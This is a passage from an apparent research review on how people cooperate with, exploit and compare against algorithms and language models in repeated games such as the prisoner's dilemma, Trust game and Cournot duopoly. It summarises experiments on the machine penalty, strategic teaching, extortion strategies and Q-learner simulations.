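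Practice did not reduce the penalty. In the first supergame, more than half of the participants opened by cooperating with each type of opponent, and the differences grew in later supergames. This would be expected with the payoff maximiser, which never opened by cooperating at the two lower values of δ. With the imitator, the increase just missed statistical significance.

At δ = 0.85, the payoff maximiser always cooperated in the first round, but people did so only 57% of the time. People averaged 87 points a round and the payoff maximiser averaged 56, while mutual cooperation would have given each of them 90. It is hard to say how much of people's reluctance to cooperate was because their partner was a machine, since the researchers had also told them that it aimed to maximise its own payoff. People might also have cooperated less with a person described that way.

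### Expectations, guilt and the machine's payoff

People might cooperate less with a machine because they expect it to defect. If so, a machine could get them to cooperate by proving reliable. But if they expect it to cooperate and feel free to exploit it, a reputation for reliability could make them cooperate even less. The 2019 experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because the researchers did not ask participants what they expected. Blonski and colleagues asked people what goal they thought their opponents had, but do not report the answers.

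Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) tested the two explanations directly in *Algorithm exploitation*. Participants played each game once, without talking, and predicted what their partner would do. In the Trust game, the first player can end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and taking 100 while the first player gets nothing. In the Stag Hunt, two players who cooperate get 100 each. A player who defects when the other cooperates gets a safe 50, so players gain nothing by exploiting a cooperator.

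| Game | Expected cooperation from a person | Expected cooperation from an AI | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust, second player** | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
| **Chicken** | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| **Stag Hunt** | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |

The Trust game gives the clearest evidence because the second player already knows that the partner has cooperated, so expectations about the partner's move cannot explain the 41-point gap. The evidence from the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken is weaker. Both gaps were significant only because the researchers used one-sided tests, which look for a difference in one direction.

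Karpus and colleagues found no significant gap in the Stag Hunt, which fits the idea that people cooperate less with an AI only when they can gain by it. But their groups had only about 100 people each. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) found a gap of the same size, 76% against 70%, which was clearly significant with more than 1,900 people. Nobody gains by exploiting a partner in this game, so expectations probably matter too.

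People may exploit machines more readily because they feel less guilty about it. In a further game designed to make exploitation unmistakable, Karpus and colleagues found that people felt much less guilty about exploiting a cooperative AI than a cooperative person. But they asked about guilt only after people had made their choice, so the answers could partly be justifications for it.

A comparison between countries supports the same conclusion. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people in Japan with the earlier American participants. Both groups played the Trust game and the prisoner's dilemma once, without talking. On a guilt scale from 0 to 6, Americans averaged 1.5 after exploiting a person and 0.7 after exploiting an AI, while people in Japan felt about equally guilty after exploiting either.

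In Japan, 66% of second players in the Trust game cooperated with a person and 56% with an AI, a much smaller gap than in the United States. In the prisoner's dilemma, 41% cooperated with a person and 42% with an AI. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting a penalty of the size observed in Japan, so it cannot rule one out. It does show that the penalty in the Trust game was smaller in Japan than in the United States, but it does not show that guilt was the reason.

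People may also see no reason to leave money for a machine that cannot spend it. von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, tested this by varying who received the machine's earnings. Some participants divided money with a partner who had no say, so they had no reason to think about what the partner would do. Others decided after the partner had made a move. Participants received no feedback between decisions and could not talk to their partner. They chose the more generous option in the following shares of decisions:

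| Who received the partner's earnings | Generous choices |
|---|---|
| **A human partner** | 30% |
| **An uninvolved person, on the machine's behalf** | 24% |
| **The machine's programmer** | 24% |
| **The machine itself** | 13% |
| **Nobody** | 9% |
| **Participants were not told** | 14% |

Telling participants that a person would receive the machine's earnings closed about three-fifths of the gap between a human partner and a machine whose earnings the researchers did not explain. Of the 160 earlier experiments that von Schenk and colleagues reviewed, 132 did not tell participants what happened to the machine's earnings, so much of the penalty in those experiments could come from a belief that the money goes to nobody. An algorithm that bargains for a customer or a company would face less of this penalty.

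People still cooperate less with a machine when another person receives its payoffs, but the difference is smaller. Dvorak and colleagues had ChatGPT make decisions for real participants, who received the payoffs. In a prisoner's dilemma played once and without conversation, people cooperated 49% of the time when ChatGPT decided for the other person and 56% when the other person decided. They expected less kindness from ChatGPT and said they cared less about an equal outcome when it was deciding. Most participants made separate choices for the two cases, which may have encouraged them to treat the cases differently.

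Dvorak and colleagues found no drop in cooperative behaviour when participants did not know whether ChatGPT or the other person would decide, even though participants expected others to delegate to ChatGPT. Knowing that a partner might be a machine evidently has a different effect from knowing that it is one. So results from matches with hidden identities may not apply when players are told that their partner is a machine, even if the original participants suspected that some partners were programs.

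### Why studies with chat found no penalty

In *Playing Against the Machine*, people who talked with their partner before every round cooperated at least as much with GPT-5.2 as with another person. Talking may make the machine label matter less, because a player who has just agreed on a plan with the machine has less need to guess what machines usually do, and may feel bound by the agreement.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* that conversation alone is not enough. Chinese students played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each time, so nobody could reward or punish a partner later. The two players exchanged messages before each choice. Some students played other students, and the rest played agents running on GPT-4, which the researchers had instructed to be selfish, cooperative or fair. The fair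 agents gave slightly more weight to their own interests than to the pair's.

Students who knew they were playing a machine cooperated with the fair agents about as much as with other students, but significantly less with the selfish and cooperative agents. The cooperative agents kept all their promises, so people could exploit them safely. When Wang and colleagues told different students only that their partners were "intelligent machines or humans", the main results were the same. The lower cooperation with cooperative agents may therefore have more to do with how those agents played than with students being told they were machines.

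Students cooperated as much with the fair agents as with each other, but the label may still have had an effect. They more often reached agreements to cooperate with the fair agents than with each other, but they also broke those agreements more often. The agents' skill at making agreements may have offset the students' greater willingness to cheat a machine.

The same could be true of GPT-5.2. Its 8-point lead over a human partner could mean that its reliable play added 8 points and the label had no effect, or that its play added 18 points and the label subtracted 10. *Playing Against the Machine* cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because none of its participants talked to a person they believed was an AI, or to an AI they believed was a person. It also had no human pairs who played without talking, so it cannot show whether there was a penalty that conversation could have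 removed.

The results with chat therefore do not contradict the 2019 finding, which was about how a label affected silent play with S++. Attitudes to machines may have changed since 2019, but Blonski and colleagues still found a penalty in silent repeated games in data from late 2023 and early 2024. The success of S# with messages does not show how people respond to a partner they know is a program, because its partners did not know that it was one.

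A better test would add chat to the 2019 design and test every combination of real partner, announced partner, and chat or silence. It would need about 1,500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that chat removes a 10-point penalty, assuming individual cooperation rates have a standard deviation of 35 points. It would need more if the two members of each human pair tend to behave alike.

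## Testing whether people learn to exploit the algorithm

An algorithm's average score over first encounters shows how well it does with people who know nothing about it. People who deal with the same program every week will notice patterns in its play and may tell others about them. An algorithm that does well in its first 50 rounds with someone could therefore do much worse with the same person a month later.

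People who know how an algorithm works can profit by predicting its next move. If the algorithm learns from their moves, they can also choose those moves to change what it does later, which economists call strategic teaching.

### Predicting fictitious play

Suppose a person and a program each show heads or tails. The program wins 1 if the coins match, and the person wins 1 if they differ. A person who chooses at random wins half the time whatever the program does, so the person's maximin value is 0.50. The program uses fictitious play, so it shows whichever side the person has shown more often, and picks at random if the counts are equal.

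| Round | Person's earlier heads and tails | Program plays | Person plays | Person wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 0 | Either | Heads | Half the time |
| 2 | 1 and 0 | Heads | Tails | Always |
| 3 | 1 and 1 | Either | Heads | Half the time |
| 4 | 2 and 1 | Heads | Tails | Always |

The person wins 75% of the rounds by alternating between heads and tails. The pattern never shows up in the counts, because heads and tails stay almost equal. The model-based learner remembers the previous round, so it would soon detect the pattern. But its moves also follow from its counts, apart from a few random ones, so somebody who kept the same counts could predict most of its moves.

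### Experiments in games of pure conflict

In a zero-sum game, a person who averages well above the maximin value over a long match has probably found a weakness in the other player. *Learning about Learning in Games through Experimental Control of Strategic Interdependence* (Shachat and Swarthout, 2008) reviews several experiments in which people played against algorithms. In David Messick's 1967 experiment, people played a game with three actions for each player and a maximin value of about 0.16 points a round. They earned substantially more than that against fictitious play, and more still against a version that remembered only the last five rounds.

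In 2001, Giorgio Coricelli tested two versions of fictitious play in a game with four actions. One version assumed that people tend not to repeat a particular action. People won significantly more often against both versions than people in other experiments had won against each other. This is slightly weaker evidence than Messick's, because the human comparison came from separate studies.

In *Humans versus computer algorithms in repeated mixed strategy games*, Spiliopoulos (2008) had people play 100 rounds against each of three programs designed to exploit common human habits. One program exploited the habit of repeating an action after winning and changing it after losing. People relied on that habit far less against this program. They also randomised more effectively against programs that looked for longer patterns. According to Shachat and Swarthout, people could generally exploit the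 programs, even though these played the equilibrium strategy 20% of the time.

However, people can be slow to find a weakness. In a 1972 experiment by J. Fox, a computer chose between two actions at random, with fixed chances of 60% and 40%, for 200 rounds. Against this mixture, one of the person's actions earned an average of 1.6 points a round and the other lost 0.8. People chose the better action slightly more than half the time at first, and only about 75% of the time by the end. A 50-round match could easily end before most people had found the algorithm's weakness.

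### Learners that people failed to exploit

Shachat and Swarthout's own experiment tested two algorithms that economists had developed to describe how people learn. The reinforcement learner gives each action a score that rises with the payoffs it brings, and chooses actions in proportion to their scores. The experience-weighted learner also considers what unchosen actions would have earned. Both choose partly at random, so they are harder to predict than fictitious play.

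The researchers used two games with two actions each:

- **Pursue-Evade** is zero-sum. The pursuer wins 1 from the evader if both play left, 2 if both play right, and nothing if they differ. In equilibrium each plays left two-thirds of the time, and the pursuer averages 0.67.
- **Gamble-Safe** offers each player a safe action worth 1 and a gamble worth 2 or 0, depending on what the other player does. It is not zero-sum, but each player can guarantee 1 by always playing safe.

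Pairs of people first played 100 or 200 rounds, and the researchers fitted the algorithms' parameters to these matches. New pairs then played each other for 23 rounds before the researchers secretly replaced each person's partner with an algorithm. The table shows average payoffs per round against a human opponent. The researchers did not test the experience-weighted learner in Gamble-Safe because their method could not fit it to the human data.

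| Game and role | People | Reinforcement learner | Experience-weighted learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pursue-Evade, pursuer** | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| **Pursue-Evade, evader** | −0.67 | −0.68 | −0.72 |
| **Gamble-Safe, row** | 0.99 | 0.90 | Not tested |
| **Gamble-Safe, column** | 1.08 | 1.08 | Not tested |

The algorithms never did significantly better than people, and in two of the six comparisons they did significantly worse, but they were better than people at detecting habits. When a person played one action too often, the algorithm usually shifted towards the best reply. In one role in Gamble-Safe, the person's habits explained 96% of the variation in how the algorithm played.

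These shifts were too small to be profitable. One person played safe in every round of Gamble-Safe, which made gambling worth exactly 2 to the algorithm. The algorithm still gambled only about 70% of the time, so it averaged about 1.70.

Shachat and Swarthout attribute the algorithms' two clear defeats mainly to their weak responses rather than to clever opponents. In most roles, people played much as they did against other people, and the researchers found no sign that people had detected or exploited the algorithms' gradual adjustments. Randomness seems to have protected these learners from exploitation while lowering their earnings. People also had no reason to look for a program's weaknesses, since they did not know they were playing one.

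Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi, in *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, told their 76 participants that they faced an adaptive algorithm. Each participant played 100 rounds against fictitious play and 100 against the "influence model". Both programs form beliefs about the opponent, and the influence model also estimates how its own moves change what the opponent does next. A purely reward-based learner appeared only in simulations.

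The game gave both players the same average payoff in equilibrium. In one role, the action with the highest possible payoff was the one to choose most often, while in the other it was the one to choose least often. People in the first role earned more against fictitious play than against the influence model. In the second role, the opponent made no difference to earnings, probably because people were tempted by the large payoff and chose that action too often. A test using only the second role would have missed the weakness of fictitious play.

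### Teaching an algorithm to give way

Strategic teaching is most useful where the players' interests partly coincide, because a learner may accept a poor deal if refusing would leave it worse off. Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues studied this in *Rage Against the Machines* (a 2008 working paper, published in a journal in 2010), using a game in which two firms sell the same product. For 40 rounds, a person and a program each chose how much to produce. The price was 109 minus their total output, with a minimum of zero, and each unit cost 1 to make.

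In equilibrium, each firm produces 36 units and earns 1,296. If both produce only 27, each earns 1,458. One firm can also earn 1,458 by producing 54 every time if the other responds by producing 27, but the other then earns only 729.

One of the five programs played the best reply to the person's previous output, with a little random variation. Its target was half the difference between 108 and that output, so a person who kept producing 54 units could push it down to 27. About 19% of people on their first attempt against this program produced at least 50 units in nearly every round, compared with 32% of returning players.

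One player found something better, a four-round cycle:

| Person's output | Program's output, without random variation | Person's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 108 | 33 | −108 |
| 70 | 0 | 2,660 |
| 54 | 19 | 1,890 |
| 42 | 27 | 1,638 |

Flooding the market causes a small loss but drives the program out for the next round. This cycle averages 1,520 a round, only 2 less than the best possible cycle. This player commented, "tricked him".

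The other programs used fictitious play, reinforcement learning, trial and error, and imitation of whichever firm had just earned more. People earned more than every program except the imitation program. Returning players outperformed a simulated player that knew exactly what three of the programs would do next but ignored how its own choices affected later rounds. They could not have done that through prediction alone, so they must have influenced what the programs did.

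The imitator would score very well on a benchmark that measured only resistance to exploitation, because nobody could beat it by much. But people also earned little against it. When a person raised output to gain an advantage, the imitator copied the increase, which drove down both firms' profits. People's average profit on their first attempt was less than half of what they earned against the best-reply program. Some people did learn from this, as only 1% of first-time players began with low output against the imitator, compared with 16% of returning players.

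The study is unusually informative about experience because it has 681 first attempts and 580 repeats. But most repeats came from internet players who chose to come back and could pick the same program again, so they may have been keener or more skilled than the rest. The laboratory data avoid this problem because all 50 participants had to play the same program twice. They seemed to improve less, though they had only one chance to repeat.

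People also knew that they were playing machines. Their average output was 33% above equilibrium (17% in the laboratory), whereas people in a similar experiment with human pairs produced about 9% less than equilibrium. Tests that hide an algorithm's identity may therefore underestimate how aggressively people will play when they know they face an algorithm.

### Extortion and generosity

People can learn how to respond to a program that never changes its strategy, even though they cannot teach it. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can force a fixed relation between the two players' average payoffs. A player using an extortionate strategy does this to take most of the gain from cooperation. The other player maximizes their own payoff by cooperating in every round, but still earns less than the extortioner. A generous strategy also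 rewards full cooperation, but the player using it earns less than the other player whenever cooperation is incomplete.

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 students each played 60 rounds against one of four such programs, two extortionate and two generous. The students were not told what kind of partner they had. Mutual cooperation paid each player €0.30 and mutual defection €0.10. A lone defector got €0.50 and a lone cooperator nothing.

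The stronger extortioner cooperated 69% of the time after mutual cooperation and 54% of the time after it alone had defected, but never after the person had defected. The stronger generous program always cooperated after the person had cooperated, and sometimes after the person had defected. The table gives average payoffs per round, with people's actual averages calculated from their total pay.

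| | Strong extortion | Strong generosity |
|---|---|---|
| **Program's actual average** | €0.19 | €0.24 |
| **Person's actual average** | €0.13 | €0.28 |
| **Program's average if the person always cooperated** | €0.37 | €0.30 |
| **Person's average if the person always cooperated** | €0.19 | €0.30 |

The extortioner finished ahead of its human partners but earned less than the generous program. People cooperated in 34% of rounds with the two extortionate programs and in 68% with the two generous ones. By not cooperating fully with the strongly extortionate program, they gave up about six cents a round and cost the program about 18 cents. Hilbe and colleagues interpret this as costly punishment. More than half of the participants said equality had affected their decisions.

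People's lead over the generous program does not mean that they had found a profitable weakness. Constant defection would have earned them an average of €0.22, less than the €0.30 available from constant cooperation. People seem to have learned this, because their cooperation with the generous programs rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten.

*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) repeated the experiment with the two stronger programs and 256 students. It varied the number of rounds (60 or 500) and whether the students knew their partner was a computer. Payoffs were ten times as large in points, so mutual cooperation was worth 3 points.

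When people knew they were playing a computer and played 500 rounds, the extortionate program averaged 2.94 per round and the generous program 2.26. The extortionate program's average rose to 3.13 in the last 60 rounds, more than constant mutual cooperation would have earned it. People cooperated with it 56% of the time in the first 100 rounds and 76% in the last 100. In the other three conditions, the extortionate program did no better than the generous one, and it did worse at both game lengths when people did not know they were playing a computer.

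Experience therefore made people more willing to accept a bad deal from a program that would never offer a better one. The fixed relation between the payoffs implies that people averaged about 1.65 against the extortioner and 2.75 against the generous program. If the program had been able to learn, holding out might have changed its behaviour, and giving in would have been a mistake.

Extortion between people is less reliable. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people try to extort each other but succeed only in games where extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts caused cooperation to break down.

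### A test with experienced opponents

If people will meet an algorithm repeatedly, its benchmark should have each person play several supergames against it. People need to know that they are facing the same program each time. Dürsch and colleagues labelled their programs with Greek letters, which identified each program without revealing how it worked.

With practice, people would get better at both the game itself and playing the program. To separate the two, researchers could have half the participants practice against the program under test and the other half practice for the same amount of time against a different program, then have everyone play a final supergame against the one under test. If the program earned less against the people who had already played it, the difference would measure how much they had learned to exploit it. Human pairs should also meet repeatedly, because people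 can learn to exploit each other too.

The payment rule should reward people for finding weaknesses, for instance with a large prize for the highest total earnings. It should not reward finishing ahead of the program, because people might then sacrifice their own earnings to lower the program's. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, extortionate players earned more than generous ones only when their €10 bonus was included.

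The 2014 and 2019 experiments with S++ did not test whether people learn to exploit it. In 2019 each person played a single game, and in 2014 people did not know which partner was S++, so they could not deliberately use what they had learned about it.

The design of S++ offers some protection. Its trigger strategies make breaking a deal unprofitable, so an opponent would have to lower the algorithm's aspiration level instead. Suppose that S++ starts with an aspiration level of 3 in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0, 1, 3 and 5, and a person defects until it will accept a deal worth 1.5 a round to itself and 4 to the person. If both earn 1 a round in the meantime, this takes about 138 rounds at Crandall's learning rate. By then the person has earned about 276 points less than under mutual cooperation, and needs about 276 rounds of the better deal to make up the loss.

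This attack is useless in a 50-round match, and because S++ starts over with each partner, the person would have to repeat the whole attack in the next match. A version that remembered its partners would be more vulnerable, because its aspiration level would stay low from one match to the next. But the calculation covers only one method of attack, and the four-round cycle that beat the best-reply program suggests that motivated people may find others.

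*Playing Against the Machine* comes closer to the proposed test, because its participants knowingly played seven supergames against GPT-5.2 and could earn more by exploiting it. Mutual cooperation rose over those games, which doesn't suggest that participants were learning to exploit the chatbot. But the games were short, and there is little to exploit in a chatbot that plays the prisoner's dilemma much like tit-for-tat. Chicken would be a harder test, because a person who learned that the chatbot backs down under pressure could exploit this from the first round of every later game.

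## Comparing people and algorithms that never play each other

Researchers can avoid the time limit on matches with people by comparing people and algorithms only in self-play or against the same programmed opponent. The algorithm can then train for as long as it needs, and the human data can come from experiments run years ago. The results show whether people and algorithms behave alike, but not how they would play against each other.

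### Training Q-learners for millions of rounds

Kasberger and colleagues compared people with Q-learning programs in twelve versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Their basic Q-learner remembers one round, so it has the same four states as the model-based learner. It makes no estimate of what its partner will do. It keeps a table of eight numbers, one for each action in each state, and each number Q(s, a) is its current estimate of the total discounted payoff from choosing action a in state s and then playing as well as it can. After every round it updates only the number for the choice it has just made:

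Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) Q(s, a) + η [payoff + δ × highest Q in the next state]

The learning rate η, set to 0.15, determines how much each round changes the estimate. The parameter δ is the program's discount factor and the human players' continuation probability.

In these games, defecting against a cooperator paid 50, mutual defection 25, and cooperating with a defector 12. The reward R for mutual cooperation varied. With R = 48 and δ = 0.90, every estimate starts at about 60. If the players both cooperated in the previous round and do so again, the program's estimate for cooperating rises to 0.85 × 60 + 0.15 × (48 + 0.90 × 60) = 66.3. Even if both players cooperated in every round, the estimate would reach only about 283 after 50 rounds, while permanent mutual cooperation is worth 480.

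They would not cooperate in every round, because the program also explores by choosing at random. The chance of a random choice starts at 100% and falls gradually. In the baseline version, it falls slowly enough that random choices alone update each of the eight numbers about 20 times. That takes at least 160 random choices, so the program is still choosing at random more than half the time in round 100.

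The researchers trained each pair of programs until neither had changed its preferred action in any state for 100 million rounds, or until they had played a billion rounds in total. At ten seconds a round, 100 million rounds would take a person about 32 years. They then switched off learning and exploration and measured cooperation over another 1,000 rounds. They repeated this with 1,000 new pairs for every combination of settings.

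In Düsseldorf and Potsdam, 240 new participants played the four versions with R of at least 40 and δ of at least 0.90. Each person played up to about 15 supergames with changing partners. Earlier experiments supplied the human data for the other eight versions. The table gives the share of cooperative choices, first for people and then for the baseline programs.

| δ | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
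| **0.50** | 8%, 0% | 21%, 0% | 45%, 3% |
| **0.75** | 19%, 0% | 60%, 0.4% | 68%, 31% |
| **0.90** | 36%, 9% | 80%, 39% | 89%, 66% |
| **0.95** | 52%, 38% | 83%, 55% | 88%, 60% |

People cooperated more in all twelve versions, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. They cooperated a little even at R = 32 and δ = 0.50, the only version in which no equilibrium can support cooperation.

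The 41-point gap at R = 40 and δ = 0.90 was not significant, although the smaller 28-point gap at R = 48 and δ = 0.95 was. This is probably because the programs' results in the first case were nearly all or nothing, with a standard deviation of 45 points. The significance test ranks individual results, and the pairs of programs that cooperated all the time would have outranked most of the human groups. There were also only six human groups to rank, each with ten people.

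### How exploration and matching changed the result

Whether the programs cooperate more than people depends on their settings. When Kasberger and colleagues slowed the decline in exploration, so that each number got about 1,000 random updates instead of 20, the programs cooperated more than people in two versions of the game. At δ = 0.95, they cooperated 85% of the time with R = 40 and 91% with R = 48, two to four points more than people. But with R = 32, their cooperation fell from 38% to about 8%. More exploration raised cooperation where it was already attractive and mostly lowered it elsewhere. The researchers could not find one group of settings that made the programs more cooperative than people in every version.

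The comparison also depends on how players are matched. The people changed partners after each supergame, while each program trained with a single partner throughout. When the researchers rematched the programs in groups of ten, as in the human experiments, the programs cooperated less than 10% of the time unless δ was 0.95 and R was at least 40. This fairer comparison widened the gap between the programs and people, but the larger groups also took longer to train, which may account for some of the change.

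Kasberger and colleagues state that their results "do not speak to the transient dynamics during learning". People were ahead even though their figures include their first attempts at the game, while the programs' figures leave out everything before their play settled. But the results after training do not show how a program would perform if it started learning when it met a person, since that person would face mostly random choices for the first hundred rounds.

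A company could train the program before releasing it. The company's customers would then face the strategy the program had already learned, so that strategy matters as well as how often the program cooperates.

### Estimating strategies from choices

Researchers can read a Q-learner's strategy directly from its table by looking up which action has the higher number in each state. They have to infer people's strategies from their choices, usually with strategy frequency estimation, which Dal Bó and Fréchette introduced in 2011. *Playing Against the Machine* also uses this method to estimate the shares of strategies.

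The researcher lists candidate strategies and assumes that each player follows one of them, apart from occasional mistakes. Let σ be the probability that a player makes the choice the strategy prescribes in a given round. If a strategy correctly predicts k of a player's n choices, the probability of seeing those choices from someone using it is

σᵏ(1 − σ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Each player's strategy is unknown, so the method averages this probability over the candidate strategies, weighting each by φ, its unknown share of the population. It then estimates σ and the shares by finding the values that maximize the sum of the logarithms of these averages over all players.

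Suppose there are only two candidates, tit-for-tat and the harsh trigger strategy (economists call it grim trigger), and that σ is 0.9. Three people each play five rounds, where C means cooperate and D means defect:

| | Partner's choices | Player's choices | Probability under tit-for-tat | Probability under harsh trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | C D C C C | C C D C C | 0.590 | 0.007 |
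| **Player 2** | C D C C C | C C D D D | 0.007 | 0.590 |
| **Player 3** | C C C C C | C C C C C | 0.590 | 0.590 |

Player 1 forgives the defection after one round, as tit-for-tat prescribes. The harsh trigger strategy gets the last two choices wrong, so its probability is 0.9³ × 0.1² = 0.007. Player 2 is the reverse case. If tit-for-tat's share is φ, the likelihood of all three records is

(0.590φ + 0.007(1 − φ)) × (0.007φ + 0.590(1 − φ)) × 0.590.

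This is about 0.053 when φ is 0.5 and 0.021 when φ is 0.9. The maximum is at 0.5, so the method estimates that half the population uses each strategy. Player 3 does not affect this estimate, because the partner never defects.

Trained Q-learners create the same difficulty, since they stop making mistakes and may never reach the situations in which two strategies would differ. Kasberger and colleagues therefore made one program in each pair depart from its strategy in three randomly chosen rounds and recorded how the other responded. For programs with a one-round memory, the estimated strategies closely matched those in their Q-tables.

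The list of candidate strategies also matters, because the method can only divide players among the strategies on it. At R = 48 and δ = 0.95, the full list of 25 strategies predicted 99% of the programs' choices. A list restricted to strategies that people commonly use predicted only 65%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

### The same cooperation rate from different strategies

In the four versions with the new participants, tit-for-tat, the harsh trigger strategy and their close variants accounted for 83% to 95% of people's estimated strategies. The baseline programs almost never learned the harsh trigger strategy. At R = 48 and δ = 0.95, 64% of them learned a strategy that Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift-lose-shift, which cooperates only if both players defected in the previous round. Two programs using it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so they cooperate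 half the time.

This strategy looks foolish, since either program could gain by defecting when the other is about to cooperate. It can arise when both programs begin by defecting in every state and then happen to try cooperating after mutual defection at around the same time. Both earn R, so both raise their estimate of the value of cooperating in that state. Their estimates may never come to favor cooperating in the other three states. The strategy became more common as δ rose from 0.90 to 0.95 at R = 48, which is why the programs' cooperation fell from 66% to 60%.

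When the programs explored more, their most common strategy in the more cooperative games was win-stay-lose-shift, which cooperates if both players made the same choice in the previous round and defects if they made different ones. At R = 48 and δ = 0.95, these heavily exploring programs and people had similar cooperation rates, 91% and 88% respectively.

The difference appears when two players are cooperating at R = 48 and one of them defects once by mistake. If one of the two uses win-stay-lose-shift, we assume that player makes the mistake.

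| Pair | What happens next | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| **Two win-stay-lose-shift players** | Both defect once, then cooperate again | Back to 48 each |
| **Two tit-for-tat players** | They take turns defecting | 31 each |
| **Win-stay-lose-shift and tit-for-tat** | A three-round cycle with no mutual cooperation | 29 each |
| **Win-stay-lose-shift and harsh trigger** | The trigger player defects forever, and the other alternates | 18.5 for the program's strategy, 37.5 for the trigger player |

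Win-stay-lose-shift recovers quickly with its copy because both players defect in the round after a slip and then both return to cooperation. If it slips against tit-for-tat, it defects again in the next round, cooperates while tit-for-tat is still retaliating, and then defects just as tit-for-tat returns to cooperation. A program that cooperates 91% of the time with its own kind could therefore lose mutual cooperation with a tit-for-tat player after one mistake and not regain it until one of them made another.

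None of these pairings comes from an experiment with people, who might notice the cycle and break it. The calculation shows only that two groups can have nearly equal cooperation rates and still not cooperate with each other.

### Predicting people's cooperation from Q-learners

Q-learners could still help predict which games people will find it easy to cooperate in. Schaefer (2023), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared simulated Q-learners with a large collection of laboratory results from people playing under similar conditions. The correlation between the Q-learners' and people's cooperation rates was consistently above 0.8.

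This fits better with the results of Kasberger and colleagues than it seems. Correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together and ignores any constant difference between them. In the table of twelve games, people cooperated 29 points more than the baseline programs on average, but the correlation between the two sets of rates is 0.87. People and programs tended to cooperate less in the same games, and the programs cooperated less than people in nearly every game.

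Schaefer also proposed a way to predict when cooperation will emerge, which refines the basin of attraction. It is based on an imagined large population in which some players use the harsh trigger strategy, the rest always defect, and whichever strategy earns more becomes more common. This population is like a ball on a ridge between two valleys, one where everyone cooperates and one where everyone defects. The size of the basin depends only on where the top of the ridge is, but Schaefer's measure also depends on how far the ball would fall on each side. It divides the drop towards cooperation by the drop towards defection.

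The slope at each point is x(1 − x) times the advantage of the trigger strategy over always defecting, where x is the share of trigger players. The drop on each side is the total of these slopes from the ridge to the valley floor. Schaefer found that a ratio of the two drops near δ/(1 − δ) predicted well when cooperation begins to emerge among people.

With the payoffs of the 2014 prisoner's dilemma and δ = 0.75, the ratio is about 43, above the critical value of 3. If the payoff for cooperating with a defector were −0.40 instead of 0, the ratio would be about 2.2. Schaefer's rule therefore favours cooperation only in the first game. The older rule favours it in both, because the basin of always defecting covers less than half the possible beliefs in each (0.20 and 0.43).

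The Q-learners in this study never stopped exploring, choosing at random 1% to 10% of the time. The rule for them corrects for this exploration, but Schaefer dropped the correction when applying the rule to people. The rule's success with human data is therefore a useful regularity, but only weak evidence that people learn the way Q-learners do.

### Language models need no training in the game

A language model can play sensibly from the first round because its training text includes a lot about games and people. The researcher describes the payoffs and the earlier rounds in a prompt and asks for the next choice. Language models can therefore play people directly, but comparing them with existing human results is far cheaper.

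In a previous version of their paper, Kasberger and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's cooperation did not respond to changes in R or δ. Averages can be misleading for a model like that, because it could match people's average cooperation over twelve games and still be wrong about nearly every game.

Akata, Schulz and colleagues, in *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), had GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and two older OpenAI models play ten-round games with each other and with simple programs. GPT-4 had the best results overall. In the prisoner's dilemma, after one program defected once, GPT-4 never cooperated with it again, even though the program cooperated for the rest of the game.

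GPT-4 defected in each of the last nine rounds and earned 90 points, because defecting against a cooperator was worth 10 points a round. Forgiving the other player would have earned it 72, since mutual cooperation was worth 8. But the other player was a program that could not retaliate, and a person probably would have. GPT-4 did start cooperating again when the researchers told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes.

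GPT-4 did badly in the Battle of the Sexes, in which the players get nothing unless they choose the same option. One option gives them 10 and 7 and the other gives them 7 and 10, so alternating between the options gives each player an average of 8.5. People often find this solution. When GPT-4 faced a program that alternated, it kept choosing the option that gave it more and averaged 5. It could predict what the program would do but did not act on this. It coordinated better when asked to state a prediction before choosing.

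Akata and colleagues then had GPT-4 play both games with people, which most studies of this kind leave out. GPT-4 coordinated and cooperated more successfully when it was prompted to predict the person's choice before making its own, and people more often believed that it was human. This is good evidence that the prompt helps in live play. The study compared GPT-4 with and without this prompt, so it does not show that either version was as good a partner as a person.

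### Newer models and human cooperation rates

The largest recent comparison, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), covers 25 models and 38 games. The models played each other and simple programs such as tit-for-tat. In ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 56%.

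Affonso compares these rates with an average of about 37% for people, but that figure comes from games played only once. In the repeated games that Kasberger and colleagues collected, people's cooperation ranged from 8% to 89%. Almost any of the 25 models could therefore look either more cooperative or less cooperative than people, depending on which human experiment it was compared with.

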